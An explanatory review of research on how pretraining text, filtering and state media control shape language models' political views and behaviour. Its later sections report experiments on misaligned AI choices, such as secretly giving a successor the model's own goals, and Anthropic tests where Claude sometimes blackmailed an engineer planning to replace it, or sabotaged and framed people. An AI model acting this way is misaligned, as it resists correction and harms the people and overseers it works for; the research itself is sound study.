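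Correlation also doesn't measure differences in level. If a model scored 0.3 higher than its corpus on every issue, the correlation would still be 1.

Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, tested whether models' opinions are closer to those in their training data or to the public's. They used 32 US Supreme Court cases for which a survey had recorded public opinion. For each case, they searched five corpora for keywords, then had Llama 3 70B score how strongly each document supported the court's decision. A search about a lethal-injection case, for example, found 206 documents in Dolma.

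Answers from two versions of an earlier Olmo model correlated at 0.57 and 0.63 with Dolma, their training corpus, but not significantly with survey respondents. The higher figure means Dolma's scores account for about 40% of the variation in that model's answers across cases. Some models did not fit this pattern. Llama 3 70B's answers correlated at 0.53 with a corpus similar to its training data and at 0.48 with Democrats' views, a difference that could be due to chance. A model called T0 correlated significantly only with the public as a whole, and BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, had no significant correlation with the corpora closest to its training data.

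Xu and colleagues' results have the same weakness as Ceron's. GPT-4o matched Dolma and two other public corpora significantly better than it matched the survey respondents, although OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4o's training data. A close match with a corpus therefore isn't evidence that a model learned from it. Llama 3 70B was also both one of the models tested and the model that scored the documents, so any lean in its judgments could make the corpora look more like its own answers.

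A stronger observational test would check whether models differ in the same direction as their training corpora on the issues where those corpora differ. Pythia and Olmo 3 might have made a useful pair, because their corpora, the Pile and Dolma 3, differ significantly on five of the eight issues, but Pythia's invalid answers make the comparison unreliable.

### Separating filtering from upstream selection

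A count gives a group's final share of a corpus, but not the stage at which that share rose or fell. Suppose farmers' posts make up about 5% of a corpus. The count would be the same whether they had been 10% of all posts until a platform closed a farming forum, or 10% of the crawled pages until a quality filter rejected half of the farmers' posts.

Comparing the corpus with the crawl it came from separates some of these causes. A researcher can run the same classifier on both and calculate a group's odds in each, meaning its share divided by everyone else's, then divide the odds in the filtered corpus by the odds in the raw crawl. A result of 1 means the filters left the group's relative size unchanged, and 0.5 means they halved it. Any imbalance already in the raw crawl came from upstream selection or from how much each group wrote.

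By Deas and colleagues' counts, C4's blocklist reduced the share of documents in African American English by about a third, from 0.11% to 0.08%. The dialect was already rare before the blocklist. C4's other rules may have removed some of it, and running the same classifier on Dodge and colleagues' least filtered version of C4 would show how much. Some text in the dialect probably never reached the crawl, because people often use it on social media that Common Crawl can't read, and many speakers write mainstream English on their websites.

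For *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) took nearly raw pages from Common Crawl's August 2024 release and identified about 128,000 mentions of people whose gender and origin they could look up. They then applied seven filters separately. They emphasize that the filters for harmful content removed a larger share of mentions of women than of men. For example, C4's word list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men, which lowered the ratio of women's to men's mentions in that group by about 2%.

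| Text | Women's share of mentions |
|---|---|
| Before filtering | 21.5% |
| After C4's word list | 21.2% |
| After a quality filter trained on Wikipedia | 22.1% |
| After a quality filter trained on pages linked from Reddit | 24.7% |

The word list barely changes women's share of mentions, and both quality filters raise it. Women made up little more than a fifth of mentions before any filters ran, so filtering can't be the main reason for the imbalance. Part of the imbalance may come from the method, which recognized only people with Wikipedia pages, most of whom are men. The test also understates the effect of C4's blocklist, because it removed only single sentences, while C4 drops the whole document.

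An average can also hide a large effect on a smaller group. Among Western women, the harmful-content filters removed pornographic actors most often, although that occupation wasn't among the five most common before filtering.

Ceron and colleagues did not sample the raw crawl, so there are no comparable before-and-after figures for the political ratios in their study. The known influences on those ratios point in different directions. In Gururangan and colleagues' study, school newspapers from Democratic-leaning counties tended to score higher on GPT-3's quality filter, so a filter that ignores politics could still favor one side. But left-leaning news outlets block AI crawlers more often than right-leaning ones, which should move newer crawls to the right. Dolmino 3 was filtered more strictly than Dolma 3 and has almost the same ratio of left to right, but it also draws on different sources.

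Testing filters separately doesn't show their combined effect, because they partly overlap. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples, one toxicity classifier flagged only 36% of the sentences that another had flagged. To measure the combined effect, a researcher would have to run the whole sequence of filters in the developer's order, but developers rarely disclose enough to allow this. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that newer ones usually describe their filters only in general terms. They found no mention of filtering for harmful content in the DeepSeek-V3 report, for example.

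Even a perfect comparison would not explain why the raw crawl contains the text it does. To tell the kinds of upstream selection apart, a researcher needs text with a record of publication that predates any crawl, such as articles that a government required newspapers to print.

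## State control of media, traced from publication to model answers

China's central government sometimes sends newspapers a script and requires them to print it. Researchers have traced many printed articles back to these directives, so they know the government shaped the text before any crawler collected it. In *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues used such articles to trace this influence to the answers of commercial chatbots. The paper contains five studies of China and one study of 37 other countries.

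The researchers started with two collections of what the paper calls "state-coordinated media". The first is 530,694 articles from commercial as well as party newspapers, which an earlier project had attributed to government scripts after searching about 10 million articles from 2012 to 2022. The second is 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping, through approved content.

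### Scripted text in an open corpus

CulturaX is an open multilingual corpus made from filtered versions of Common Crawl. Waight and colleagues compared its 189 million Chinese-language documents with the state-coordinated articles by looking for shared five-word sequences. Each pair received a score from 0 (none in common) to 1 (identical), and a score of at least 0.2 counted as a match. Two assistants read pairs that scored just above this threshold. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, either between the two documents or from a shared source, and the other judged that 95% did.

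About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%. Among documents that mentioned particular Chinese leaders or political institutions, the rate ranged from 3% to 24%. Documents about soccer or the weather matched at roughly the overall rate. These percentages count documents rather than words, and most matching documents shared only some passages with a state-coordinated article.

The paper reports 41 times as many matches as documents from Chinese Wikipedia, but it found the matches by searching for copied text and counted the Wikipedia documents by web address. When the researchers searched for text copied from Wikipedia in the same way, the ratio was about 12.

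Only 12.2% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website, compared with 7.6% of all Chinese documents in CulturaX. The ten sites with the most matches included the Chinese government's portal and the state news agency Xinhua, but also a biotech company, a machinery manufacturer and a site for reading novels. Waight and colleagues think more of the matches come from official wording spreading across the Chinese internet than from newspapers carrying the scripts themselves. Their list of sites is incomplete, so the true share from government and news sites is probably somewhat higher than 12.2%.

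A developer therefore couldn't remove most of this text with a list of banned domains. Dropping every known government and news site would remove 7.6% of the Chinese documents, but the share with state-coordinated passages would fall only from 1.64% to about 1.56%. Counting by website would also misstate whose views a corpus contains, because it would attribute the government's words to the machinery manufacturer.

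### Phrases that commercial models have memorized

Outsiders can't search the training text of commercial models, but models sometimes memorize passages that appear often in it. Waight and colleagues chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text. They gave the first half of each phrase to three OpenAI models and two Anthropic models and checked whether each model produced nearly the same ending. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases.

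A model might correctly complete a phrase that wasn't in its training data if the phrase could end in only one way, so the researchers checked how each opening continued in about 9.5 million Chinese documents. Only 6% of the state openings always continued the same way, compared with 44% of the others. The state phrases should therefore have been harder to complete correctly, and the models very probably learned them in training. The test doesn't show how much state-coordinated text the models were trained on, because the researchers deliberately picked phrases that a model was likely to memorize.

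### Training one model on three kinds of Chinese text

To find out whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers took Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining. They made three versions, each with a different corpus:

- scripted newspaper articles
- unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
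- Chinese web pages from CulturaX of similar length, without any that resembled state-coordinated media

The experiment would have been hard to interpret with scripted articles alone, because any Chinese text, or any newspaper coverage of the same events, might make a model more favorable to China's government. People writing in Chinese may, for example, tend to be kinder about China than people writing in English. The web pages show the effect of Chinese text in general, and the unscripted articles show the effect of ordinary state-controlled news. If the scripted articles have a larger effect than either, the scripts are probably the reason.

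All three versions then received the same training in following instructions, mostly in English. The researchers asked them 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's and judged which reflected better on China. An unchanged model would win about half of these comparisons. After 6,400 training examples of at most 512 tokens each, the version trained on scripted articles won almost 80%. Web pages and unscripted articles also made the model more favorable, but by less, so Chinese text in general explains only part of the effect.

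The versions answered the question "Is China an autocracy?" as follows:

| Further training | Answer, in summary |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| Chinese web pages | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |
| Unscripted newspaper articles | No, it has a hybrid system |
| Scripted newspaper articles | No, it is a democratic country |

Other answers fit the pattern less clearly. When asked whether local elections in China are fair, the version trained on web pages answered yes and wrongly described a multi-party system, while the version trained on unscripted news mentioned unfair rules. The 80% figure measures how often the answers became more favorable, not by how much.

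The comparison isolates only the effect of the scripts, because the unscripted articles also came from state-controlled newspapers and many of the web pages came from a censored internet. The full effect of state control could therefore be larger than the gap between the versions. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they can't reproduce a model that never learned from state-controlled media.

Other features of the experiment may exaggerate the effect. The Chinese articles came near the end of the model's training, and later text tends to have more influence. When the researchers translated the instruction training into Chinese, the effect shrank, which suggests that post-training can partly offset what a model learned earlier. The pattern also appeared in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B.

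### Asking the same question in Chinese and English

The version of Llama trained on scripted news became more favorable to China in other languages too. The change was largest in simplified Chinese, the language of the articles, followed by traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with it. English answers changed less. If commercial models learned from the same kind of text, they should be more favorable to China's government in Chinese than in English.

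Nine research assistants tested this by comparing pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to 70 questions about China. One answer in each pair was originally in Chinese, but the assistants read both in the same language, so they couldn't tell which. They judged the Chinese answer more favorable 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8% for questions about other countries. In a larger test, AI judges rated the Chinese answer more favorable 69% of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet, 73% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude 3 Opus. Several models' Chinese answers were also more favorable to Russia and North Korea, but there was no clear pattern for the United States or Britain.

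The difference persisted when the researchers used real users' questions: 822 prompts about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. They estimated that 1.7% of WildChat's Chinese-language conversations opened with a request about Chinese politics. In a sample of 98, 29 users asked for information or an opinion, while 46 wanted the model to write something, often a school essay or a work document, so a slanted answer may reach many readers who never see the prompt.

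### 37 countries

If state control of the press affects models through their training text, then in countries with a less free press, models should describe the government more favorably in the national language than in English. Waight and colleagues tested this in 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. For each country, they asked four models roughly 134 questions in both languages.

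The prediction held. In countries with little press freedom, such as Turkmenistan and Vietnam, answers tended to be more favorable in the national language. In the freest countries, such as Norway and Estonia, the two Claude models' answers differed little between languages, while the OpenAI models were sometimes more critical in the national language.

The link with press freedom helps answer the objection that the Chinese results may simply reflect people writing more warmly about their own country in their own language. If that were the main cause, Norwegian and Estonian should show a similar gap. The link mostly disappeared when the questions were about the United States instead, which is evidence against the possibility that models give blander, more positive answers in languages they know poorly. Replacing English with Spanish as the comparison language left the results largely unchanged.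 So did replacing it with Chinese, except for Claude 3 Sonnet.

The pattern is a correlation across 37 countries, only six of which have the worst press-freedom rating. Developers might also put less post-training into Turkmen than into Danish, which could leave more of the pretraining text's slant in place. Waight and colleagues concede that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, some of them benign, but they argue that state media control best fits all six studies.

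### Newer models

The paper's audits ran between late 2023 and early 2025 on models that developers have since replaced. For publication, Waight and colleagues repeated the tests of memorized phrases, Chinese prompts and national languages on the newest models and posted the results on a companion website. Newer models tended to be even more favorable to China in Chinese.

A model can be biased and still show only a small gap between languages. *Cross-Model Audit*, a page on the same website, points out that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, favors China in both Chinese and English, so its answers in the two languages differ little. In the original paper, an earlier DeepSeek model gave more favorable answers than GPT-4o to 99% of the prompts about China. A developer could also use post-training to make a model's answers agree across languages, which would remove the gap but not necessarily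 the influence behind it.

### State media in smaller languages

There is a vast amount of Chinese text online, which dilutes any one source. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found 118 million state media articles in 114 languages in FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart. "State media" here includes editorially independent broadcasters, such as the BBC, as well as government-controlled outlets, such as Russia's RT. The last column below is the product of the other two.

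| Language | Pages from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets | Pages from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |

Li and colleagues found that state media supplied only 0.2% of Chinese pages, although China controls its media much more tightly than Norway does. Waight and colleagues matched text instead and found 1.64%, about eight times as much. The two studies used different corpora, but their methods should also produce a large difference. Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own websites, so they missed copies and official wording elsewhere. Their figures for Uyghur and Belarusian may be too low for the same reason.

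The state-controlled outlets that publish in a language don't all serve the same government. They include the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Radio Free Asia, because the database that Li and colleagues used reclassified the agency as state-controlled in 2025. So the Uyghur figure doesn't show how much of the text is pro-Beijing.

In English, controlled outlets' share of state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Part of the rise came in 2016, when pages from controlled outlets more than doubled. Li and colleagues attribute the jump since late 2024 to publishers opting out of crawling. Pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, while those from controlled outlets changed much less.

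State media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages over the same period. Controlled outlets rose from about 0.14% of all English pages to 0.18%, while independent ones fell from 0.22% to about 0.01%. Most of the increase in the controlled outlets' share of state media therefore came from the decline in independent outlets' pages. The size of the increase depends on how outlets are labeled. Li and colleagues applied each outlet's 2025 status to every year, but with labels from 2022, the controlled share rises from 33% to 82%.

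Governments also differ in how much they publish for foreigners. The dataset has 215,984 different English-language articles from Russia's controlled outlets and 4,066 from Ukraine's. The researchers sorted the statements in these articles into 1,476 topics, and more than 1,100 topics contained statements only from the Russian outlets. For example, a developer with an English corpus would get the Russian outlets' account of the Libyan civil war but none from Ukraine's.

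### What censorship leaves out

Censorship removes text from the web and discourages people from writing it. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, compared Chinese Wikipedia, which China has blocked since 2015, with Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia run by the Chinese search company Baidu. Baidu Baike reviews every edit before publication and requires editors to register their real names. On sensitive subjects, it accepts only government media as sources. In 2019, Baidu Baike had 16 times as many entries as Chinese Wikipedia, partly because of the block. A study of a 2005 block of Chinese Wikipedia found that contributions fell even among editors outside mainland China, who could still reach the site but had lost much of their audience.

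Yang and Roberts studied word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, with similar numbers for words that appear in similar contexts. They measured whether words for a concept such as democracy were closer to words like "stability" or to words like "chaos". Democracy, freedom and collective action were closer to chaos in the embeddings made from Baidu Baike than in those made from Wikipedia, and the Communist Party was closer to stability.

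The results were different for dissidents. On a general list of positive and negative words, the Baidu Baike embeddings did not place them closer to the negative ones. Yang and Roberts think Baidu Baike had too little text about them to create a strong association either way. Of 18 people the party denounces, 12 had more pages linking to them on Wikipedia than on Baidu Baike, even though Wikipedia is much smaller. When censors remove almost all text about a subject, a model trained on the rest may form only weak associations with it rather than negative ones.

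Yang and Roberts also trained three types of software to label news headlines as positive or negative. They trained each type on the same examples and changed only the embeddings. Overall accuracy barely changed, but with the Baidu Baike embeddings, the software was more likely to label headlines about freedom or collective action as negative. For example, it gave that label to a headline saying Taiwan's president hoped Hong Kong could enjoy democracy. The difference was smallest in the most accurate type of software.

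Yang and Roberts can't separate the effect of censorship from other differences between the two encyclopedias, such as who chooses to edit them. They also doubt that a developer could correct the problem afterwards, because it is hard to work out which views are missing.

### A developer that removed the subject

Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, faced this problem with Russian text when it built an open model for 34 European languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team first removed websites that spread propaganda or were under European Union sanctions. They still found a lot of anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western material, which is unsurprising if state wording spreads in Russian as it does in Chinese. They then used software to sort the Russian text into 200 groups by topic and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics,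 history, war or LGBT people, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

Bergmanis and colleagues argue that Russian law has already filtered what Russian pages say about the war in Ukraine. Publicly opposing the war can bring up to 15 years in prison, so these pages mostly express one view, whatever Russians think. They also cite reports on the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to get into AI training data than to reach human readers.

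Deleting text by topic also removes dissent, because an exile's essay against the war has the same keywords as an official's speech in favor of it. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, for instance from forums. There is also no evidence that the filter worked. They didn't train a second model without it, because of the cost, and they haven't tested the finished model for political bias.

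### Moderation and advertising without a script

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it produces a large amount of text on a subject, words its main ideas consistently, and publishes in a language that is spoken mainly in one country and has little other training text. They found signs of similar influence outside state media in a small study of official vaccination schedules. But health ministries also publish standard wording, so that study is little evidence about institutions with no common message.

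Commercial moderation meets none of these conditions well. A platform that deletes abuse doesn't supply a replacement text for thousands of sites to copy. Advertising comes closer, since machine-translated advice pages can make up much of the text in a small language, and AI-written business pages share a cheerful tone. But the owners of these pages share no political position, so any effect is more likely to show in a model's tone and choice of subjects than in its support for a particular government.

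The version of Llama trained on unscripted news offers the closest comparison. The journalists who wrote that news worked under shared limits on what they could print, and the model still became more favorable to China's government. Shared limits might therefore be enough to shift a model, even if nobody dictates the words. The comparison is imperfect because the limits on Chinese newspapers all protect the same government, whereas an advertiser that avoids stories about war does so whichever side they take.

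The Llama experiment also added text, whereas moderation mostly removes it. If removal leaves a gap, like the one in Baidu Baike's coverage of dissidents, a test of whether answers are favorable or unfavorable could miss it.

Commercial selection would be harder to trace from publication to model answers, at both ends. Researchers have no script to match, although they could instead use a community that a platform banned on a known date. They would also lack a convenient comparison language, because the largest platforms and ad networks operate in English and in most languages a researcher might compare with it.

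## Experiments that change the training text and measure the model

Researchers can study how training text affects a model's answers without tracing where the text came from. They train models that differ only in their training text, then compare the answers. The Llama 2 experiment with Chinese newspapers did this by training an existing model further on extra text. Other researchers have trained models from scratch on altered corpora, which is closer to what happens when the mix of text in a web crawl changes.

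### Adding and removing text about AI

The web contains a lot of fiction in which machines deceive people or refuse to be switched off, and a lot of technical writing that warns of the same behavior. A model trained on this text may later, in the role of an AI assistant, behave the way the text leads it to predict an AI would. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this idea on models with 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Each model learned from 500 billion tokens of filtered Common Crawl text, then from 50 billion tokens of longer or higher-quality text in a second stage, midtraining. The main comparison has four versions:

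- an unfiltered model, trained on the ordinary text
- a filtered model, trained without the 9.3% of the pretraining text that a blocklist flagged as being about AI or about hostile non-human minds (repeats of other documents filled the gap)
- a model trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which AIs act against their developers' or users' wishes, which researchers call misaligned behavior
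- a model trained on the ordinary text plus the same amount of synthetic documents in which AIs face similar situations and behave well

The test has 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one question, the model must design its successor, and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the questions from blog posts, podcasts and textbooks about AI safety. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 had no matching documents, so they tested whether any effect carried over to new situations.

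| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned-AI documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned-AI documents added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing the existing discussion of AI. Adding bad examples had only a small effect, and none on questions without matching documents.

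The gap between the unfiltered and filtered models may partly come from the test format. Tice and colleagues asked each question with the two actions in both orders, so a model that always picked the first one would score exactly 50%. The unfiltered model had the strongest preference for one position, which would pull its score towards 50% whatever it had learned about AI. The researchers also trained each version only once because of the cost. Chance variation between training runs could explain a difference of 6 percentage points, but it is unlikely to explain a fall from 45% to 9%.

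The added documents were also unusually targeted. Tice and colleagues generated about 2,800 aligned documents for each matching question. In a separate test, they added public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion. These novels reduced misaligned choices much less, perhaps because most of the text was about plot and scenery.

### The same models after post-training

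All the models then went through the same post-training, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The researchers also trained versions in which the synthetic documents appeared only in an extra stage of one billion tokens at the end of pretraining. These versions had about a tenth as much synthetic text as the others. The table gives the rates for questions with matching documents.

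| Training text | Before post-training | After | After, if told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| AI text filtered out | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Misaligned-AI documents throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Misaligned-AI documents only at the end | 73.5% | 45.7% | 42.6% |
| Aligned-AI documents throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Aligned-AI documents only at the end | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

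The most surprising result is in the third row, where the model that had seen misaligned AIs throughout its training ended up making fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that plentiful examples of bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to target. But when the same kind of document came only at the end, the model ended up making more misaligned choices than the unfiltered one. There is no good explanation yet for why the timing reversed the effect. The third-row model's misaligned choices fell sharply during midtraining, even though the share of misaligned documents in its text hadn't changed.

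Filtering out AI text made less difference after post-training. The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models shrank from 14 percentage points to 4, although it was almost 10 when the researchers told both models that they were AI assistants.

Stronger post-training might have reduced the differences further. The safety examples were mostly about toxic or dangerous requests, not deception or seeking power, and the researchers left out the reinforcement learning that leading developers now use. They otherwise followed the post-training recipe for Olmo 3 7B. That model was trained without any of the synthetic documents and made misaligned choices on 15.2% of the questions, close to the 13.2% for the model given aligned documents throughout. Differences in how developers train their models can therefore matter about as much as the documents did.

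The experiment shows that 1% of a corpus can strongly affect a model's choices on the subject of that text. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of political text on the web, because the added text was synthetic and about AI, and the models were tested on choices they made as an AI. A newspaper's reporting on taxes doesn't describe the assistant's own role in this way.

### Why toxic text can make correction easier

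An earlier experiment offers one explanation for the surprising result in the third row. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on C4 and added text from 4chan, a message board with a lot of abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, training two models at each step.

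They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One method, steering, shifts the model's internal numbers away from the pattern that goes with toxic text while the model is writing. The scores below measure how toxic the models' responses were to a set of prompts called ToxiGen, on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is more toxic.

| Correction | C4 only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
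| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction not to be toxic | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Without correction, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic. With any of the corrections, it was less toxic.

Li and colleagues explain this by how a model stores concepts. A concept roughly corresponds to a direction in the space of the model's internal numbers. There are more concepts than dimensions, so some directions overlap. The researchers measure a concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

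*E*(*i*) = max |*v*(*i*) · *v*(*j*)|

Here *v*(*i*) and *v*(*j*) are the unit-length directions of two different concepts. The result is 0 if concept *i* is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it shares a line with one of them. If the directions for toxicity and medicine overlap, for example, pushing the model away from toxicity also disturbs what it writes about medicine.

In a tiny network that had to learn 12 patterns in only four dimensions, patterns that were rare in the training data overlapped more with others, and adding examples of them reduced the overlap. Results from the billion-parameter models were consistent with this. Simple classifiers recognized toxic text slightly better from the internal activations of the model trained with 25% 4chan text than from those of the model trained on C4 alone.

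The benefit depends on the method and the test. Training on example conversations, the most common first step in post-training, brought a gain of less than two points. Steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so a fair comparison needs models that it has worsened by about the same amount. In that comparison, the 4chan model scored 8.2 on ToxiGen and the C4 model scored 19.8. But on a second set of prompts, the 4chan model lost its advantage, scoring 14.3 to the C4 model's 13.3.

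If this also happens in larger models, a platform that deletes abuse could make future models less toxic after pretraining but slightly harder to correct. The size of the effect outside the laboratory is unknown. Bans on Reddit or Twitter are not known to have produced anything close to a corpus with 10% 4chan text. With steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan text increased to 10%, then rose again at higher shares. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the best amount by trial.

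### Partisan text in older models

In the classic experiment on politics, Feng, Park and colleagues (*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, 2023) continued the pretraining of two 2019 models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, separately on each of six corpora. The corpora were similar in size and came from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news outlets and from matching groups of Reddit communities. The researchers first used a classifier to remove hateful posts, so that any effect would come from ordinary partisan writing.

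They scored the models with the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that gives a social score and an economic score, each from −10 (liberal or left) to 10 (conservative or right). RoBERTa can't hold a conversation, so the researchers gave it each statement followed by "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities it assigned to words such as "agree" and "disagree" in the gap.

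The models generally moved towards the politics of their new training text, but not far. RoBERTa's social score changed by an average of 1.60 points after training on Reddit text and 0.64 after news, and its economic score by 0.61 after Reddit text and 0.90 after news. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit text, which moved the social score from 2.97 to −3.03. More text and more passes through it didn't push the model to either extreme.

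The shifts also affected how versions of RoBERTa performed when Feng and colleagues trained them to detect hate speech and misinformation. The version with left-leaning news text scored 89.9 at detecting hate speech against Black people, compared with 88.0 for the one with right-leaning Reddit text. Left-leaning versions were stricter about misinformation from right-leaning outlets than from left-leaning ones, while right-leaning versions were stricter about left-leaning outlets. A company that moderates posts with such a model could therefore pass the slant of the model's training text on to the text available for training later models.

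These results are mainly of historical interest. Neither model went through the post-training used to make modern assistants, and critics of the Political Compass say its statements are vague and its scoring unclear. Each added corpus was also entirely partisan or entirely centrist, whereas upstream selection changes the proportions within a mixed corpus.

### Does post-training override the corpus?

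There is evidence on both sides. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that post-training is easy to undo because it uses so little text. They treat a model as a way of compressing its training data. Text that the model predicts well takes less space to store, and a model of limited size can't store everything equally well. When further training disturbs the model, they predict that its fit to each earlier dataset will worsen in inverse proportion to the dataset's size:

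size of dataset × change in fit = roughly the same for every dataset

They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring more. The models in the experiment on AI text were trained on about 550 billion tokens in pretraining and midtraining, then on about 4 billion tokens of example conversations. By this rule, a little further training would damage the models' fit to the conversations about 140 times as much as their fit to the earlier text.

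Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe conversations or positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 unsafe conversations or negative reviews. Models trained on more of the safe or positive examples did better at first but deteriorated faster once the second round of training began. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

These experiments show that a small amount of contrary training can undo post-training. They don't show that a model drifts back to its corpus in normal use, because the researchers deliberately trained it in the opposite direction, on unsafe conversations and negative reviews that aren't a sample of a pretraining corpus. The rule also considers only the amount of text, though its order can matter more. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, before post-training, half a billion tokens of synthetic text at the end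 had a larger effect on the models' choices than ten times as much spread throughout.

*Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' stances on contested questions through post-training. Most of the change came early in the first stage, when the models were trained on example conversations. After training on WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, the probability that a small Llama 3 model would take a neutral stance changed by 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on the Alpaca dataset gave the same model different stances, although both datasets are mainly meant to teach models to follow instructions. The next stage, training on preferred and rejected answers, changed the stances little.

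The two findings are compatible. Post-training may determine what a model normally says about immigration, even if a little more training may change it. Neither study varied the pretraining corpus, so neither measures how much of a finished assistant's opinions come from it. The opinions in WildChat also came partly from ChatGPT, which had its own pretraining corpus, so a model trained on such conversations could pick up the effects of upstream selection indirectly.

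The pretraining corpus can also influence post-training through the reward model, which scores a model's answers so that further training can favor the better ones. Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models kept value differences from their underlying language models, though training on enough examples of human preferences narrowed these differences. Two companies that start from different language models could therefore use the same examples and still reward somewhat different answers.

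How much of the earlier training survives also depends on the content of post-training. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) started with a Llama model that had received extra training on synthetic text about compassion, then trained one copy on general helpfulness and another on computer code. The copy trained on code did 32 percentage points better on English questions about the treatment of animals and 26 points better in other languages, although all the post-training was in English. Code presumably has less to do with compassion than general helpfulness does, so training on it may have done less to disturb what the model had already learned.

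*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined how models internally represent five moral themes, such as loyalty, from a theory in psychology. Models had a separate direction for each theme before any post-training, and post-training strengthened or weakened these directions without creating them. This is evidence that post-training works with distinctions learned from the corpus. The finding doesn't establish which side a model will take, because a model needs a representation of loyalty to argue for or against it.

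### Situations that post-training doesn't cover

Post-training can't include every situation a model will meet. Anthropic found such a gap in Claude 4. In fictional tests, the model learned that an engineer planned to replace it and found evidence that the engineer was having an affair. It sometimes used the affair for blackmail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the main cause was a lack of relevant safety training. Nearly all of Claude's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, but in the tests it could use software tools to act on its own. They argue that without training for this situation, Claude fell back on expectations about AI that it had learned from its pretraining text, many of which probably came from science fiction.

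Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits the explanation, but it could also mean that the safety training was tied too closely to the name. The researchers didn't remove science fiction from the corpus and retrain the model. Tice and colleagues came closest to that experiment with their filtered model, which made fewer misaligned choices.

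Kutasov and colleagues then compared several remedies. The first four rows are averages over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The last row is for blackmail alone and comes from a different experiment.

| Further training | Misaligned actions before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million tokens of similar scenarios, with good behavior | 22% | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with good behavior and ethical reasoning | 22% | 3% |
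| 85 million tokens of the same | 22% | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 22% | About 1% |
| Documents about Claude's intended character, plus stories about admirable AIs | 65% | 19% |

The fourth row is the most encouraging because the advice was so unlike the test. The model only had to discuss a dilemma that the person faced. This training also improved results on a broader automated check of Claude's behavior. Training directly on scenarios like the test improved the test scores much more than it improved behavior in general, so a developer who looked only at those scores could think the problem was solved.

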